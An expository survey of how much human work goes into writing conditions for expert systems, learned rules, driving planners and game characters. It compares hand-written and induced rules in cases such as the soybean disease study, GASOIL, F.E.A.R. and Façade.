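Asking the expert too many questions can be as unhelpful as asking too few. MOLE's predecessor, MORE, looked for gaps in the knowledge base without waiting for a wrong diagnosis. In the steel-mill system, it found 18 places where a distinguishing fact might be missing, but the expert could supply a fact for only one of them. MOLE therefore postponed most such questions until an error showed that the answer would matter.

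The fixed method also reduced the work of choosing weights. MOLE starts by dividing a symptom's support equally among its possible explanations, so each of the three causes of a narrow sheet gets a third. It adjusts the numbers only if it gets test cases wrong and the expert has no further facts to add. Here better control made the conditions easier to write and tune, which suggests that a team may find its conditions hard to write partly because its control method is poor.

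### What a reusable method costs

*Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews MOLE and five other tools of this kind. In each tool, a programmer defines the method once, and people can then build many expert systems by supplying only the knowledge the method needs. Four of the tools show how much the methods differ.

| Tool | Fixed method | What the expert supplies | Results |
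|---|---|---|---|
| MOLE | explain every symptom, then choose between rival explanations | symptoms, causes, and facts that tell causes apart | nine prototypes |
| BURN | find a similar past case and adjust its answer | past cases, a measure of similarity, and adjustments | five prototypes, built in 4 to 17 days each |
| SALT | propose a value, check the constraints, and revise if one fails | formulas, constraints, and remedies | a system that configures lifts, and a scheduling prototype |
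| OPAL | follow a standard plan and adapt it to the patient | the order of treatments, and adjustments to them | 36 cancer-treatment plans in a year |

OPAL has the clearest figures. Entering a treatment plan took about six weeks by hand and about one week with OPAL. If that saving was typical, OPAL saved about 180 weeks of work over the 36 plans, or roughly three and a half person-years. It is uncertain whether this was more than the work of building OPAL. Birmingham and Klinker say that such tools are at least as complex as the expert systems they produce, and that few people have the skill to build them.

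The tools also fail when a task doesn't fit the method. SALT's developers had to change both its method and the kinds of knowledge it collected before it could handle scheduling. MOLE was unsuitable for problems where independent solutions could be combined in many ways, because somebody would have had to list every combination in advance. Its method also didn't suit a program that recommended books by matching them to readers' personalities, because a personality is not a symptom that needs an explanation.

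It can be hard to tell in advance whether a method will fit. Someone who wants help writing project proposals doesn't think of the job as an example of a general type of task, and in 1993 no reliable list matched real jobs to methods. EMYCIN's users avoided this problem by choosing subjects that resembled MYCIN's. The builders of Cyc wanted to cover everything and ended up with more than a thousand special-purpose reasoners.

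The evidence therefore supports the claim that control code is reusable much more strongly than the claim that it is easy. Rete worked for any subject, and MOLE's method worked for several kinds of machinery, but specialists had to design both. Developers who reuse control code also still have to decide what steps each new project needs and in what order to take them. In MYCIN and R1, the developers did much of this work within the rules, so the hours they spent "writing conditions" include an unknown amount of work on control.

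## Do conditions learned from data beat conditions written by experts?

Working hours don't show how much of the work went into the conditions and how much into the control code. A more direct test keeps the control code and the list of properties fixed and changes only where the conditions come from. An expert writes one set of conditions, and a program learns the other from cases people have already decided.

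### How a program learns a condition

Suppose a warehouse supervisor watches eight recordings of a person approaching a closed area and says for each one whether the guard should challenge the person or wait.

| Distance in metres | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | challenge | challenge | wait | challenge | challenge | wait | wait | wait |

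The program looks for the distance that best separates the two decisions. It uses entropy to measure how mixed a group of cases is. If *p* is the share of cases in which the guard should challenge, the entropy is:

```
H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

Entropy is 0 if every case in the group has the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly split. The information gain of a condition is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size. For a threshold of 12 metres, the arithmetic is:

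```
all eight cases:     4 challenge, 4 wait    H = 1.000
closer than 12 m:    4 challenge, 1 wait    H = 0.722
further than 12 m:   0 challenge, 3 wait    H = 0
weighted average:    5/8 × 0.722 + 3/8 × 0  = 0.451
information gain:    1.000 − 0.451          = 0.549
```

The program does the same for every point halfway between two neighbouring distances.

| Threshold in metres | 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
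|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.049 | 0.189 | **0.549** | 0.311 | 0.138 |

It therefore chooses the condition "the person is within 12 metres". Any threshold between 11 and 13 metres would separate these eight cases equally well, so the data don't support 12 over 11.5.

The condition still gives the wrong answer for the person at 7 metres. If the recordings show that this person was the only colleague among the eight, the program can split the five nearer cases again with the test "the person is a colleague", which separates them perfectly. The result is a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path can be read as a rule, such as IF the person is within 12 metres and is not a colleague, THEN challenge. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, call this kind of search greedy because the program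 takes the test that looks best at each step and doesn't compare all possible trees.

If nobody recorded who was a colleague, the program could still get all eight cases right by adding thresholds at 5.5 and 8 metres, but the guard would then ignore anybody who stood between them. Splitting the cases by badge number would be even more misleading. Everyone has a different number, so the split creates eight groups of one and gives the highest possible information gain, but it is useless for the ninth person.

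### The soybean experiment

The best-known comparison of written and learned conditions concerns soybean diseases. *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared a plant pathologist's rules with rules a program induced from diagnosed plants. Both sets covered the same 15 diseases and could refer to the same 35 properties, such as rainfall and the condition of the stem. The program learned from 290 cases, and both sets were tested on 340 others. The induced rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6 per cent of the test cases, against 71.8 per cent for the expert's rules. *Some comments on rule induction*, by Bratko and Michie, cites a similar result that the same group reported in 1976, in which the expert's rules scored 83 per cent and the induced rules over 99 per cent.

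Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham later tried to reanalyse a public copy of the data and found apparent errors in it. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, forwarded Edwards's notes to the archive that held the data. In 144 of the 340 test cases, the stem was recorded as normal even though the plant had fallen over, which is a contradiction. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Another 39 cases gave a colour for a stem canker that the plant didn't have. Edwards also couldn't reproduce the published results for the expert's rules, even the simple rule for brown stem rot, and found that the paper didn't fully explain how to evaluate them.

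The errors may not have mattered much. When Edwards removed the contradictions and reran one set of rules, they identified the right disease in an average of 83.0 per cent of cases, up from 82.9. But such errors can favour the learned rules. A program trained on swapped codes will learn the swap and do well on test cases with the same fault, while rules from an expert who correctly describes a real plant will score worse. The public copy may have differed from the files Michalski and Chilausky used, so it is unclear whether this happened in the original experiment.

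When an expert's condition conflicts with the data, it can be hard to tell which is wrong, as two of the expert's conditions about rainfall show. The expert associated one root disease with below-normal rainfall, but all ten of its cases in Edwards's data had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the expert's condition was normal rainfall or more, while the condition induced from data was normal rainfall or less. The public data matched the induced condition, but a second file from Michalski's group matched the expert's.

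Learned rules have also beaten an expert's rules in industry. Langley and Simon describe a system at the Italian chemical company Enichem that diagnosed faults in motor pumps from their vibrations. The developers first interviewed an expert and wrote the rules by hand. They then had the expert label 209 sets of measurements and used a program to learn new rules from them, which were more accurate and replaced the old ones. But the developers also gave the program causal knowledge from the expert, partly so that the expert would be more likely to accept its rules.

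Langley and Simon chose mostly systems that companies had put into use, so we can't use their review to estimate how often learning failed. Still, the soybean and pump results are evidence that an expert's own account of the conditions is not always the best available. In both cases the expert could make good decisions but wrote weaker rules than a program could derive from those decisions.

### Getting the numbers from records

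Learning from data can help even when people have already chosen every condition, because they may still get the numbers attached to those conditions wrong. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities from evidence, to calculate the probability of each of seven diseases from the patient's history and examination. The calculation required figures for how common each finding was among patients with each disease.

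Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, compared two sources for those numbers, a large collection of earlier patients' records and clinicians' estimates, in a trial with 472 patients. Using estimates would have let hospitals avoid the large surveys, but the program did significantly worse with them, according to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. This comparison is cleaner than the soybean experiment because only the program's numbers changed.

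In an earlier trial with 304 patients, de Dombal and colleagues (1972) reported that the program, using numbers from records, was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, against 79.6 per cent for the most senior clinician who had seen each patient.

An invented example helps explain why the estimates could do so much damage. Suppose four findings are each 1.5 times as common in appendicitis as in harmless pain, but a clinician estimates each ratio at 3. The simplest version of the calculation treats the findings as independent and multiplies the ratios. If the two diagnoses start out equally likely, the true ratios give odds of about 5 to 1 for appendicitis, or 84 per cent. The clinician's ratios give 81 to 1, or 99 per cent. Each estimate is only twice the true ratio, but multiplying all four makes the odds 16 times too high.

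MYCIN, by contrast, recommended much the same treatments after Clancey and Cooper rounded its certainty factors. How much effort is worth spending on the numbers therefore depends on how the control code combines them.

Using records still required careful work on the conditions. Hasman reports that the Leeds group checked whether different clinicians interpreted each item the same way. The group left out items whose interpretation varied too much and defined the rest precisely. But other hospitals used some of the terms differently, which could make the program dangerous. Family doctors also sent different kinds of patients to different hospitals, so how common each disease was varied by hospital. The developers had to train clinicians at each new site before the program could work at its best.

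### Choosing variables and weighting them

The psychologist Robyn Dawes separated the choice of variables from the choice of weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Normally a statistical procedure finds the weights that best fit the data. Dawes collected studies that used deliberately crude weights instead. Some models gave every variable the same weight after the variables were put on comparable scales. Others used random weights, except that people decided whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction.

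In one of the studies, judges used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis. In another, judges predicted graduate students' grades from facts such as test scores. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method of prediction | Neurosis or psychosis | Students' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Linear model, random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 |
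| Linear model, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Linear model, fitted weights, on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The judges had the same variables as the models and did worse than even the random weights. Dawes concluded that people are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. Equal weights predicted grades slightly better than fitted weights on new cases, so a team could have skipped the fitting. Fitting did help distinguish the psychiatric conditions, so the choice of weights sometimes matters.

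This suggests that in rule-based systems an expert should name the relevant properties and say whether each one counts for or against a conclusion, and a program should do the rest. It also narrows the claim that conditions are the hard part. A program can often choose the number in "within 12 metres" better than an expert can, but the expert still has to think of using distance. Hasman makes a related point that the performance of the early diagnostic programs depended more on the relevance of the data than on the statistical method.

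### Expert-Ease and the missing variable

By the mid-1980s, personal computer users could buy a program that learned rules. Expert-Ease, from the Glasgow company Intelligent Terminals, took a table of up to about 300 examples, each with at most 31 properties, and produced a decision tree. Its supporters hoped this would remove the bottleneck in knowledge acquisition, because experts who couldn't state their rules could still supply examples.

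In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield doubted that the bottleneck would disappear. Experts still had to choose the properties, define their possible values and pick a set of examples that covered the subject. Bloomfield asked why experts who couldn't fully explain their decisions should be any better at choosing examples. Adding one example to the table could also produce a very different tree, with tests on properties that the old tree hadn't used.

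Bloomfield's case study used ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line where X equals Y. A person soon sees the rule, but the program Expert-Ease could test only one value at a time, such as whether X was below 5, so it divided the graph into rectangles and labelled each one "yes" or "no". The examples included (8, 9), which is off the line, and (10, 10), which is on it. A new point such as (9, 9) gets the label of the rectangle it falls in. More examples would make the rectangles smaller, but the program would never arrive at "X equals Y".

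Bratko and Michie replied that the solution was to add a property that is true when X equals Y. They argued that no rule, learned or hand-written, can go beyond the language that people give it. That is correct, but the limit affects learned rules more. Someone writing rules by hand can notice the pattern and immediately add the property, whereas Expert-Ease had no way to invent it. Gaines and Compton found the same difference in the thyroid data. An expert who couldn't distinguish two cases could introduce a new property, but a program working from a fixed table couldn't.

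On the other objections, Bratko and Michie had the stronger case. They pointed to the soybean results as evidence that experts can supply good examples even when their rules are poor. They also reported that learning programs helped experts notice missing properties and discard irrelevant ones. Bloomfield had worried that a program might base its rules on patients' ages because every patient in the table had a different one. Bratko and Michie said newer programs could reliably reject such a property if they had enough examples. Michie declared his interest as a director of Intelligent Terminals in the reply.

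### How much time learning saved

British Petroleum's GASOIL is a striking example of a quickly built rule base. It designed the vessels that separate natural gas from crude oil, a configuration task like R1's. Langley and Simon report that the developers collected 1,600 examples and obtained about 2,500 rules. By 1987, four sites were using the program, which did in ten minutes a job that had taken human experts more than a day.

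Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) says GASOIL took 100 person-days to develop and estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten person-years. GASOIL's rules were therefore produced at 25 a day, compared with about three a day for R1's first 750. However, the figures originally come from Michie, and the ten person-years are an estimate for a project nobody carried out. Rules learned from data may also be smaller than R1's, since a program can split one piece of knowledge into many branches.

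The rule count also omits the work GASOIL's developers did to divide the design problem into 25 parts. They induced a separate set of rules for each part, and some sets used the conclusions of others. SACON's builders had needed a similar plan of intermediate conclusions before they could write their rules by hand. So learning saved BP from writing individual conditions, but people still had to decide how to divide the problem and connect its parts.

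American Express UK had an even quicker success with a problem that needed no such plan. A statistical method already accepted or rejected most applicants for credit, and loan officers decided the borderline 10 to 15 per cent. They were right no more than half the time. Michie and colleagues induced a decision tree from 1,014 past cases, each described by 18 properties, and it was right about 70 per cent of the borderline applicants. According to Langley and Simon, the project took less than a week, and the company started using the tree immediately. It helped that the company already had the cases and knew which loans had gone bad.

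### BOXES, where people fixed the conditions

Michie had earlier built a program that worked the other way round, with people fixing the conditions and the program learning the actions. BOXES (Michie and Chambers, 1968) learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, explain how it worked:

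1. People choose four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and the speed at which it is turning.
2. They divide each variable into intervals. With three intervals each, for example, there would be 81 combinations, or boxes.
3. Each box holds one action, left or right, which applies whenever the four values fall within it.
4. The program runs until the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. It then changes some of the actions and tries again.

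No one had to specify the action for any box. But a program that learned to balance the pole in one run usually worked in only part of the range, because it kept the pole near positions it had already learned to handle. The researchers had to combine the results of many runs. They could then simplify the boxes into eight readable rules, which checked the pole's turning speed first, then its angle, then the cart's speed and then its position. Another researcher had derived rules with the same structure from the equations of motion.

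The simplified rules also met Michie's requirement that an expert system be able to give reasons a human expert can follow. A program that made good decisions without giving such reasons might be valuable, but Michie thought it belonged in another category.

Sammut and Michie then adapted the rules by hand to keep a simulated satellite pointing in the right direction. They knew only what the satellite's sensors reported and how hard its thrusters could push. They set the thresholds slightly inside the client's specified limits and checked the three directions in order of how fast the satellite drifted in each. The rules then went through two revisions.

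| Version | Main change | Seconds to bring under control | Propellant used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of rules | one thruster fires at a time | 8,700 | 11.2 units |
| Three separate lists | all three thrusters can fire at once | 4,090 | 7.68 units |
| Three tables of 15 boxes | gentler thrusts, and often none | 5,290 | 1.66 units |

The second version used the same conditions as the first. It was more than twice as fast only because the control code no longer stopped at the first rule that applied. The third version saved most of the propellant, mainly through better actions, although it also needed finer conditions to decide when to use them. All of the experiments took less than two days, and the client said the final controller did marginally better than its own. For this task, choosing reasonable thresholds was easy, and most of the improvement came from changes to the control code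 and the actions.

### Rules and learning on the road

Research on self-driving cars offers a more recent comparison. A motion planner computes a car's path for the next few seconds from the road and the positions of other vehicles. The benchmark nuPlan tests planners in simulated versions of recorded traffic and scores them from 0 to 100 on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort.

A mostly rule-based planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, although learning had dominated research on vehicle motion planning. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The planner finds the centre line of its lane and generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. A standard formula slows the car for traffic ahead. The planner simulates and scores each proposal, then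 follows the best one. The winning entry also contained a small neural network, which improved its predictions of the human driver's path but did not change how the car drove.

The rule-based planner scored 93 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best of the older learned planners in the comparison scored 73 and 72. However, the rule-based planner contained few hand-written conditions about particular situations. Much of its strength came from trying out several plans in simulation, and its internal scores resembled the ones nuPlan used to judge it. The result is therefore better evidence for good control code than for expert-written conditions.

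By 2025 learned planners had almost caught up. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on human driving and tested it both alone and with a rule-based step that refined its plans.

| Planner | Standard test, recorded traffic | Standard test, reactive traffic | Hard test, recorded traffic | Hard test, reactive traffic |
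|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner of 2023 | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Learned planner alone | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Learned planner with rule-based refinement | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |

The combination was best in every column. The two parts probably make up for each other's weaknesses. The rule-based planner stays close to the centre of one lane, so its 15 proposals may all be unsuitable in an unusual situation. A network that imitates people can suggest a better path, but it has seen few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Checking its plans in simulation can catch some of those mistakes.

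Practice in simulation is another way to deal with such mistakes. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner by trial and error on about 500 million simulated steps. Under a simple reward, the planner earned credit for completing its route and lost credit or had to stop if it broke a rule, for example by hitting something. Without a rule-based step, the planner scored 91 in both kinds of traffic on the standard test, within two points of the 2023 winner.

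### The bitter lesson and Nielsen's reply

CaRL's result fits Rich Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ..." Sutton, a leading researcher in learning by trial and error, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually these programs are overtaken by search or learning, general methods that make better use of growing computing power.

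One of Sutton's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. The writer Michael Nielsen replied that Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. For example, a rook is usually worth less behind one of its own pawns, but Deep Blue reduced the penalty if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. That feature was critical in the second game of the match.

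Nielsen accepts that later programs support Sutton. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone, and soon outplayed any human. Nielsen disagrees with Sutton mainly about time. Sutton predicts which approach will *ultimately* win, and Nielsen points out that this could mean in five years or a hundred. He guesses that on the computers of 1997, AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to IBM's Deep Blue. If so, IBM's team was right to write expert knowledge into Deep Blue, even though a later program did better without it.

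Nielsen also points out that people still build operating systems and pocket calculators with explicit code, and argues that learning won't replace it soon. This example is weaker now that language models can write conventional software, but the programs they write still contain explicit conditions. Nielsen also cites physics problems that are almost hopeless for ordinary neural networks until researchers build in known symmetries. Without them, a network seems to need far more data and computation.

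Chess is better suited to learning conditions from data than the domains of most expert systems. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, and the rules of chess determined who had won. MYCIN's builders had no comparable simulator for patients. The bitter lesson applies most strongly where a program can practice without limit and have its results scored reliably, and people must first provide the means for both.

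### What people still write

Learning therefore changes the human work more than it removes it. Langley and Simon found that choosing the properties that describe each case was central to most of the projects they reviewed. In a survey of nearly two billion objects in the night sky, for instance, astronomers labelled some of the images as stars, galaxies and so on. A program then used the labels and standard measurements, such as brightness and area, to build a decision tree. The tree's accuracy was disappointing until the researchers and astronomers devised additional properties, calculated from the existing ones. Accuracy then reached 94 per cent, more than the astronomers required.

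Neural networks have since taken over much of this job, because they can compute useful properties directly from the pixels. But they can't compute a property that no sensor records, so a missing predicate limits a learned system just as it limits a hand-written one.

People also have to produce the examples, which can be hard. At a large American printing company, researchers wanted to know why grooves sometimes formed on the printing cylinders. They asked technicians to record conditions such as ink thickness both when the machine failed and when it ran well. The program needed the records of normal running to compare with the failures, but the technicians didn't want to waste time on a machine that was working, and persuading them took considerable effort. Once the printing teams followed the learned rules, incidents fell from 384 in 1990 to 66 in 1992.

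A system that learns by trial and error needs a reward instead of labelled examples. BOXES learned from a single failure signal, sent when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. A reward for the warehouse guard would be harder to write. If the guard lost points only when an intruder got past, it would learn to challenge everyone. The author would have to add penalties for stopping colleagues, for holding people up in a drill, and so on, so many of the exceptions from the rule base would return as terms in the reward. The author would still save some work, because a reward only has to specify which outcomes are bad, and the program can learn which situations lead to them.

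Somebody also has to decide whether the learned rules are good enough. Before an American insurer used such rules to predict breakdowns in electrical transformers, the developers compared the rules' output with an expert's diagnoses on 859 test cases and found four disagreements. That test needed an expert's judgement as much as R1's had, even though the expert wasn't asked to write the conditions.

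Conditions learned from data, like those written by experts, need maintenance as the world changes. Langley and Simon put maintenance of the knowledge base at about half the lifetime cost of an expert system, partly for this reason. At a steelworks in Jesenice, Slovenia, the staff had to judge the quality of the oil-and-water mixture that cools the rolling mill. Interviews with the expert chemist had failed to produce a usable system, so the developers induced a decision tree from the chemist's decisions. The tree worked until the factory changed the mixture and its supplier. The developers tried and failed to adjust it by hand, then collected new decisions and ran the learning program again. That succeeded only after they had worked out a new set of properties with the chemist.

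## What does it cost to write behaviour for many agents?

The Slovenian steelworks had to work out which properties to record before its learning program could be useful. A game programmer can usually skip that step, because the game already stores every character's position, health and weapon in order to draw the scene and decide who gets hit. Testing "the intruder is within 12 metres" takes a line of arithmetic, whereas a warehouse robot would first need a camera and software to find people in the picture.

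Games therefore nearly separate the work of writing conditions from the work of obtaining predicates, though some predicates still take work to obtain. For example, a guard that used the stored positions directly would see through walls. Isla (2005), the AI programmer on the shooting game Halo 2, describes how each character had its own record of possible targets, which the game updated only with what that character could perceive. A player could therefore hide from a character or surprise it. The record was a flat list of creatures and vehicles that left out lifts and loose weapons and didn't show which objects were next to each other.

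Other predicates are too slow to compute all the time. A game must search for a route to find out whether a soldier has a safe way out. F.E.A.R., another shooting game, ran that search only when deciding whether a soldier should run away, as Orkin explains in *Three States and a Plan* (2006), an account of the game's AI.

### Four places to put a condition

A finite state machine has a fixed list of states, such as patrolling and chasing, and a condition on each transition between them. With 12 states, each can lead to 11 others, so 132 transitions are possible. A 13th state adds 24 more. Most never occur, but the author has to decide which ones should. If a guard should radio for help whenever it is hurt, the author has to write a transition with that condition from patrolling, another from chasing, and so on for every state. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog about games and digital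 fiction, any change to a large state machine risks unexpected results.

Orkin's studio, Monolith, had tried to keep its state machines small in an earlier game, No One Lives Forever 2. Each character had several competing goals, and each goal contained its own state machine. But all the characters shared these machines, so a special case for one character complicated the code for all of them. For example, unfit policemen stopped to catch their breath during a chase, so the chase machine needed an extra branch. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the light when they entered a dark room, which meant working out where to insert the new behaviour in every goal's state machine.

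A behaviour tree puts the conditions on branches, and the program checks them from the top at each step. A very small tree for the guard might be:

```
take the first branch whose condition holds:
    the guard is hurt               -> radio for help
    an intruder is within 12 metres -> challenge
    otherwise                       -> patrol
```

The condition about injury now appears once, and its position gives it priority over everything below it. This is conflict resolution by a fixed order, one of the methods Davis and King listed in the 1970s, except that any branch can contain another ordered list. In Halo 2, each main branch had 10 to 20 alternatives.

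A fixed order fails when priorities depend on the situation. Halo 2's characters normally preferred fighting to climbing into a nearby vehicle, but they were supposed to get in if the player was already in it. Isla added a short entry at the top of the list, with the condition "the player is in a vehicle", that pointed to the existing behaviour for getting in. This made the exception visible on its own line. Isla handled sudden events similarly. When a leader died, the game inserted a "flee" entry into the followers' tree for a second or two. The entry had to be at the right place in the tree so that characters wouldn't stop doing something more important to flee.

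Utility systems replace yes-or-no conditions with scores. The author draws a curve for each behaviour that turns facts such as health and distance into a number, and the character does whatever scores highest. Suppose the guard's health runs from 0 to 1 and radioing for help scores 1 minus health. Chasing scores 0.8 times closeness, which falls evenly from 1 beside the intruder to 0 at 20 metres. With the intruder 5 metres away, chasing scores 0.6, so the guard stops chasing and radios for help when its health drops below 0.4. At 10 metres, chasing scores only 0.4, so the guard switches when its health drops below 0.6, although neither threshold is written in the code.

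The curves give smooth trade-offs, and two guards in slightly different positions may act differently without extra writing. But the curves are hard to adjust. Isla thought tuning scores to get a precise set of priorities was feasible with two or three behaviours, but almost impossible with 20 or more. Twenty behaviours form 190 pairs, and changing one behaviour's curve can reverse the order of any pair that includes it. Victor Yu's small weights in MYCIN had caused similar trouble. Because scores are hard to tune, Halo 2 mostly used yes-or-no conditions and ordered lists.

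In a planner, each action has its own preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which describe what it changes. In F.E.A.R., attacking requires a loaded weapon, and reloading has the effect that the weapon is loaded. Nobody writes a transition between the two. If a soldier's gun is empty, the control code finds that attacking would remove the threat and that reloading would make attacking possible, so the soldier reloads and then attacks. Every action also has a cost, and the planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost that reaches the goal.

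### What planning saved in F.E.A.R.

Monolith had one AI programmer for all of F.E.A.R.'s characters, and Orkin hoped to reduce the programmer's work by having the characters plan some of their own behaviour. Monolith cut the state machine to three states, which did little more than move a character or play an animation, and moved most of the other decisions into the planner.

Orkin illustrates the benefit by giving three characters the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy, but different actions. The soldier patrols on foot and shoots. The assassin clings to a wall and then leaps at the player. The rat has no way of attacking, so its planner finds no plan for killing and the rat keeps patrolling. When Monolith decided late in development to add flying drones, it combined the ghost's actions for moving through the air with the soldier's actions for shooting, which took little effort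 and did not risk breaking the existing characters. By Orkin's account, the lights would have been easier too, because the planner would have needed one new action, turning on the light, and one new precondition on walking.

The planner could also handle situations that nobody had written a sequence for. If a player held a door shut, a soldier would try to open it, then kick it, and finally dive through a window.

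The planner left some of the work unchanged. It controlled only individuals, and Monolith wrote separate, less formal code for squads. The programmers attached lines of dialogue to the code by hand, and needed a lot of trial and error to prevent mistakes such as a soldier asking "What's your status?" to a comrade whose limbs had just been blown off. The planner could consider only one weapon and one target at a time, so other code had to choose them. Level designers still put cover and windows in each space and marked places where soldiers could lie in wait.

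Orkin argued for planning because combinations of behaviours had become unmanageable, although older methods could have produced each behaviour on its own. F.E.A.R. is therefore evidence that more elaborate control code can reduce the work of writing conditions, much as MOLE's fixed method of diagnosis made it easier to question an expert.

The games industry nevertheless settled mainly on behaviour trees, which Gotojuch (2025), in *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning*, calls the de facto standard for game characters. GDC Vault's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, the announcement of a talk ten years after F.E.A.R., says planning had had its "ups and downs" since. One reason is computing time. Černý, Plch and colleagues (2015), in *Using Behavior Objects to Manage Complexity in Virtual Worlds*, describe work on a game with a large open world, where all the characters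 together had at most 5 milliseconds per frame, including finding routes. They ruled out planning for villagers' daily lives, although they thought it useful for small fights. They also say studios want tight control, since surprising behaviour can spoil the story.

### Kinds, pairs and copies

The work needed for one character is a poor guide to the work needed for a whole population, because three parts of it grow separately: writing each kind of character, working out how the kinds react to one another, and running every copy on the computer.

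Writing time and computing time depend on different things, as an invented example shows. A city game has 10,000 characters of 12 kinds, such as guards, thieves and shopkeepers, and each kind has 20 behaviours. Each behaviour takes four hours to write and test, and working out how two kinds react to each other takes eight hours. Each character needs one microsecond of computing time per frame.

| | 12 kinds, 10,000 copies | 12 kinds, 20,000 copies | 24 kinds, 10,000 copies |
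|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours to write | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Pairs of kinds | 66 | 66 | 276 |
| Hours on behaviours | 960 | 960 | 1,920 |
| Hours on pairs | 528 | 528 | 2,208 |
| Total authors' hours | 1,488 | 1,488 | 4,128 |
| Computing time per frame | 10 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |

Doubling the number of copies doubles the computing time but adds no work for the authors. Their hours nearly triple when the number of kinds of agent doubles, because the number of pairs of kinds more than quadruples, though the computing time doesn't change. With these figures, pairs take more of the authors' time than behaviours once there are 22 kinds.

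The 66 pairs don't include two agents of the same kind, such as two guards, or the 220 possible groups of three kinds, where exceptions can overlap as they did for the hurt guard in a drill. But many pairs need no rules, since a shopkeeper, for example, can ignore a pigeon.

Authors can also make characters react to properties, such as being armed or in uniform, instead of writing a rule for each pair of kinds. If every kind reacts to five properties, 12 kinds need 60 reactions and 24 kinds need 120, far fewer than the 276 pairs that 24 kinds form. Authors then have to choose good properties rather than write conditions about particular kinds. A thief who runs from guards but not from soldiers in similar uniforms would still need a separate rule.

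### What the copies cost

The invented figure for computing time is close to a real measurement. *A Memory-Driven Action Selection Framework for Scalable Ambient NPC Behavior* (Buitron Lopez, 2026) describes a test, on a desktop computer, of a system for background characters such as people in a market. Choosing their actions took 0.126 milliseconds per frame for 50 characters and 0.305 for 200, so each extra character added about 0.0012 milliseconds.

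At that rate, 10,000 characters would take about 12 milliseconds. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds per frame for everything, including graphics. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested range, and it is probably too low for complete characters because it leaves out route-finding, perception and combat.

Studios avoid most of this work by fully simulating only some of the crowd. Buitron Lopez reports that Assassin's Creed Unity could draw up to 10,000 people but ran the full AI for no more than 40. Hitman: Absolution had up to 300 characters in a level and fully updated between 40 and 120 of them each frame.

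Memory use can also grow with the number of copies. In Halo 2, storing every behaviour separately for each character would have taken about 192 kilobytes for 100 characters, a lot for the Xbox of the time. Isla's team reduced this to about 25 kilobytes by having all the characters share one copy of the behaviour tree and storing for each only the details of what it was doing. Adding behaviours then took no extra memory per character unless they made the tree deeper.

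Copies take more work to run when they interact. Ten thousand characters form nearly 50 million pairs, too many for a game to check, so it has to look only at neighbours. Coordinating even a few neighbours can be slow. In the game that Černý and colleagues worked on, characters queued at doors, and one with a key could go ahead if the door was locked. Settling the order took several rounds of messages, which caused a visible delay when many characters wanted to use the same door.

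### What the authors' time went into

The clearest record of authors' time comes from Façade, a one-act interactive drama. The player visits a couple, Grace and Trip, whose marriage is falling apart, and can type anything to them. Mateas and Stern (*Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture*, 2005) estimate that the writing alone took about three person-years, in addition to building the software. They produced about 2,500 short exchanges, each with one to five lines of dialogue and 40 to 200 lines of code for the words, gestures and emotions.

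That averages about two and a half hours per exchange, roughly the time each of R1's first 750 rules took. A performance lasts about 20 minutes and uses at most a quarter of the material, so the three person-years produced the equivalent of at least 80 minutes of drama for two characters.

Mateas and Stern kept the number of combinations down by making most topics independent of each other. Suppose Trip is reminiscing about Italy when the player picks up a brass ornament. Trip breaks off to talk about the ornament, then returns with a line such as "So, I was going to say, about Italy". That line works after any interruption, so they didn't have to write a separate transition back to Italy from every topic that could interrupt.

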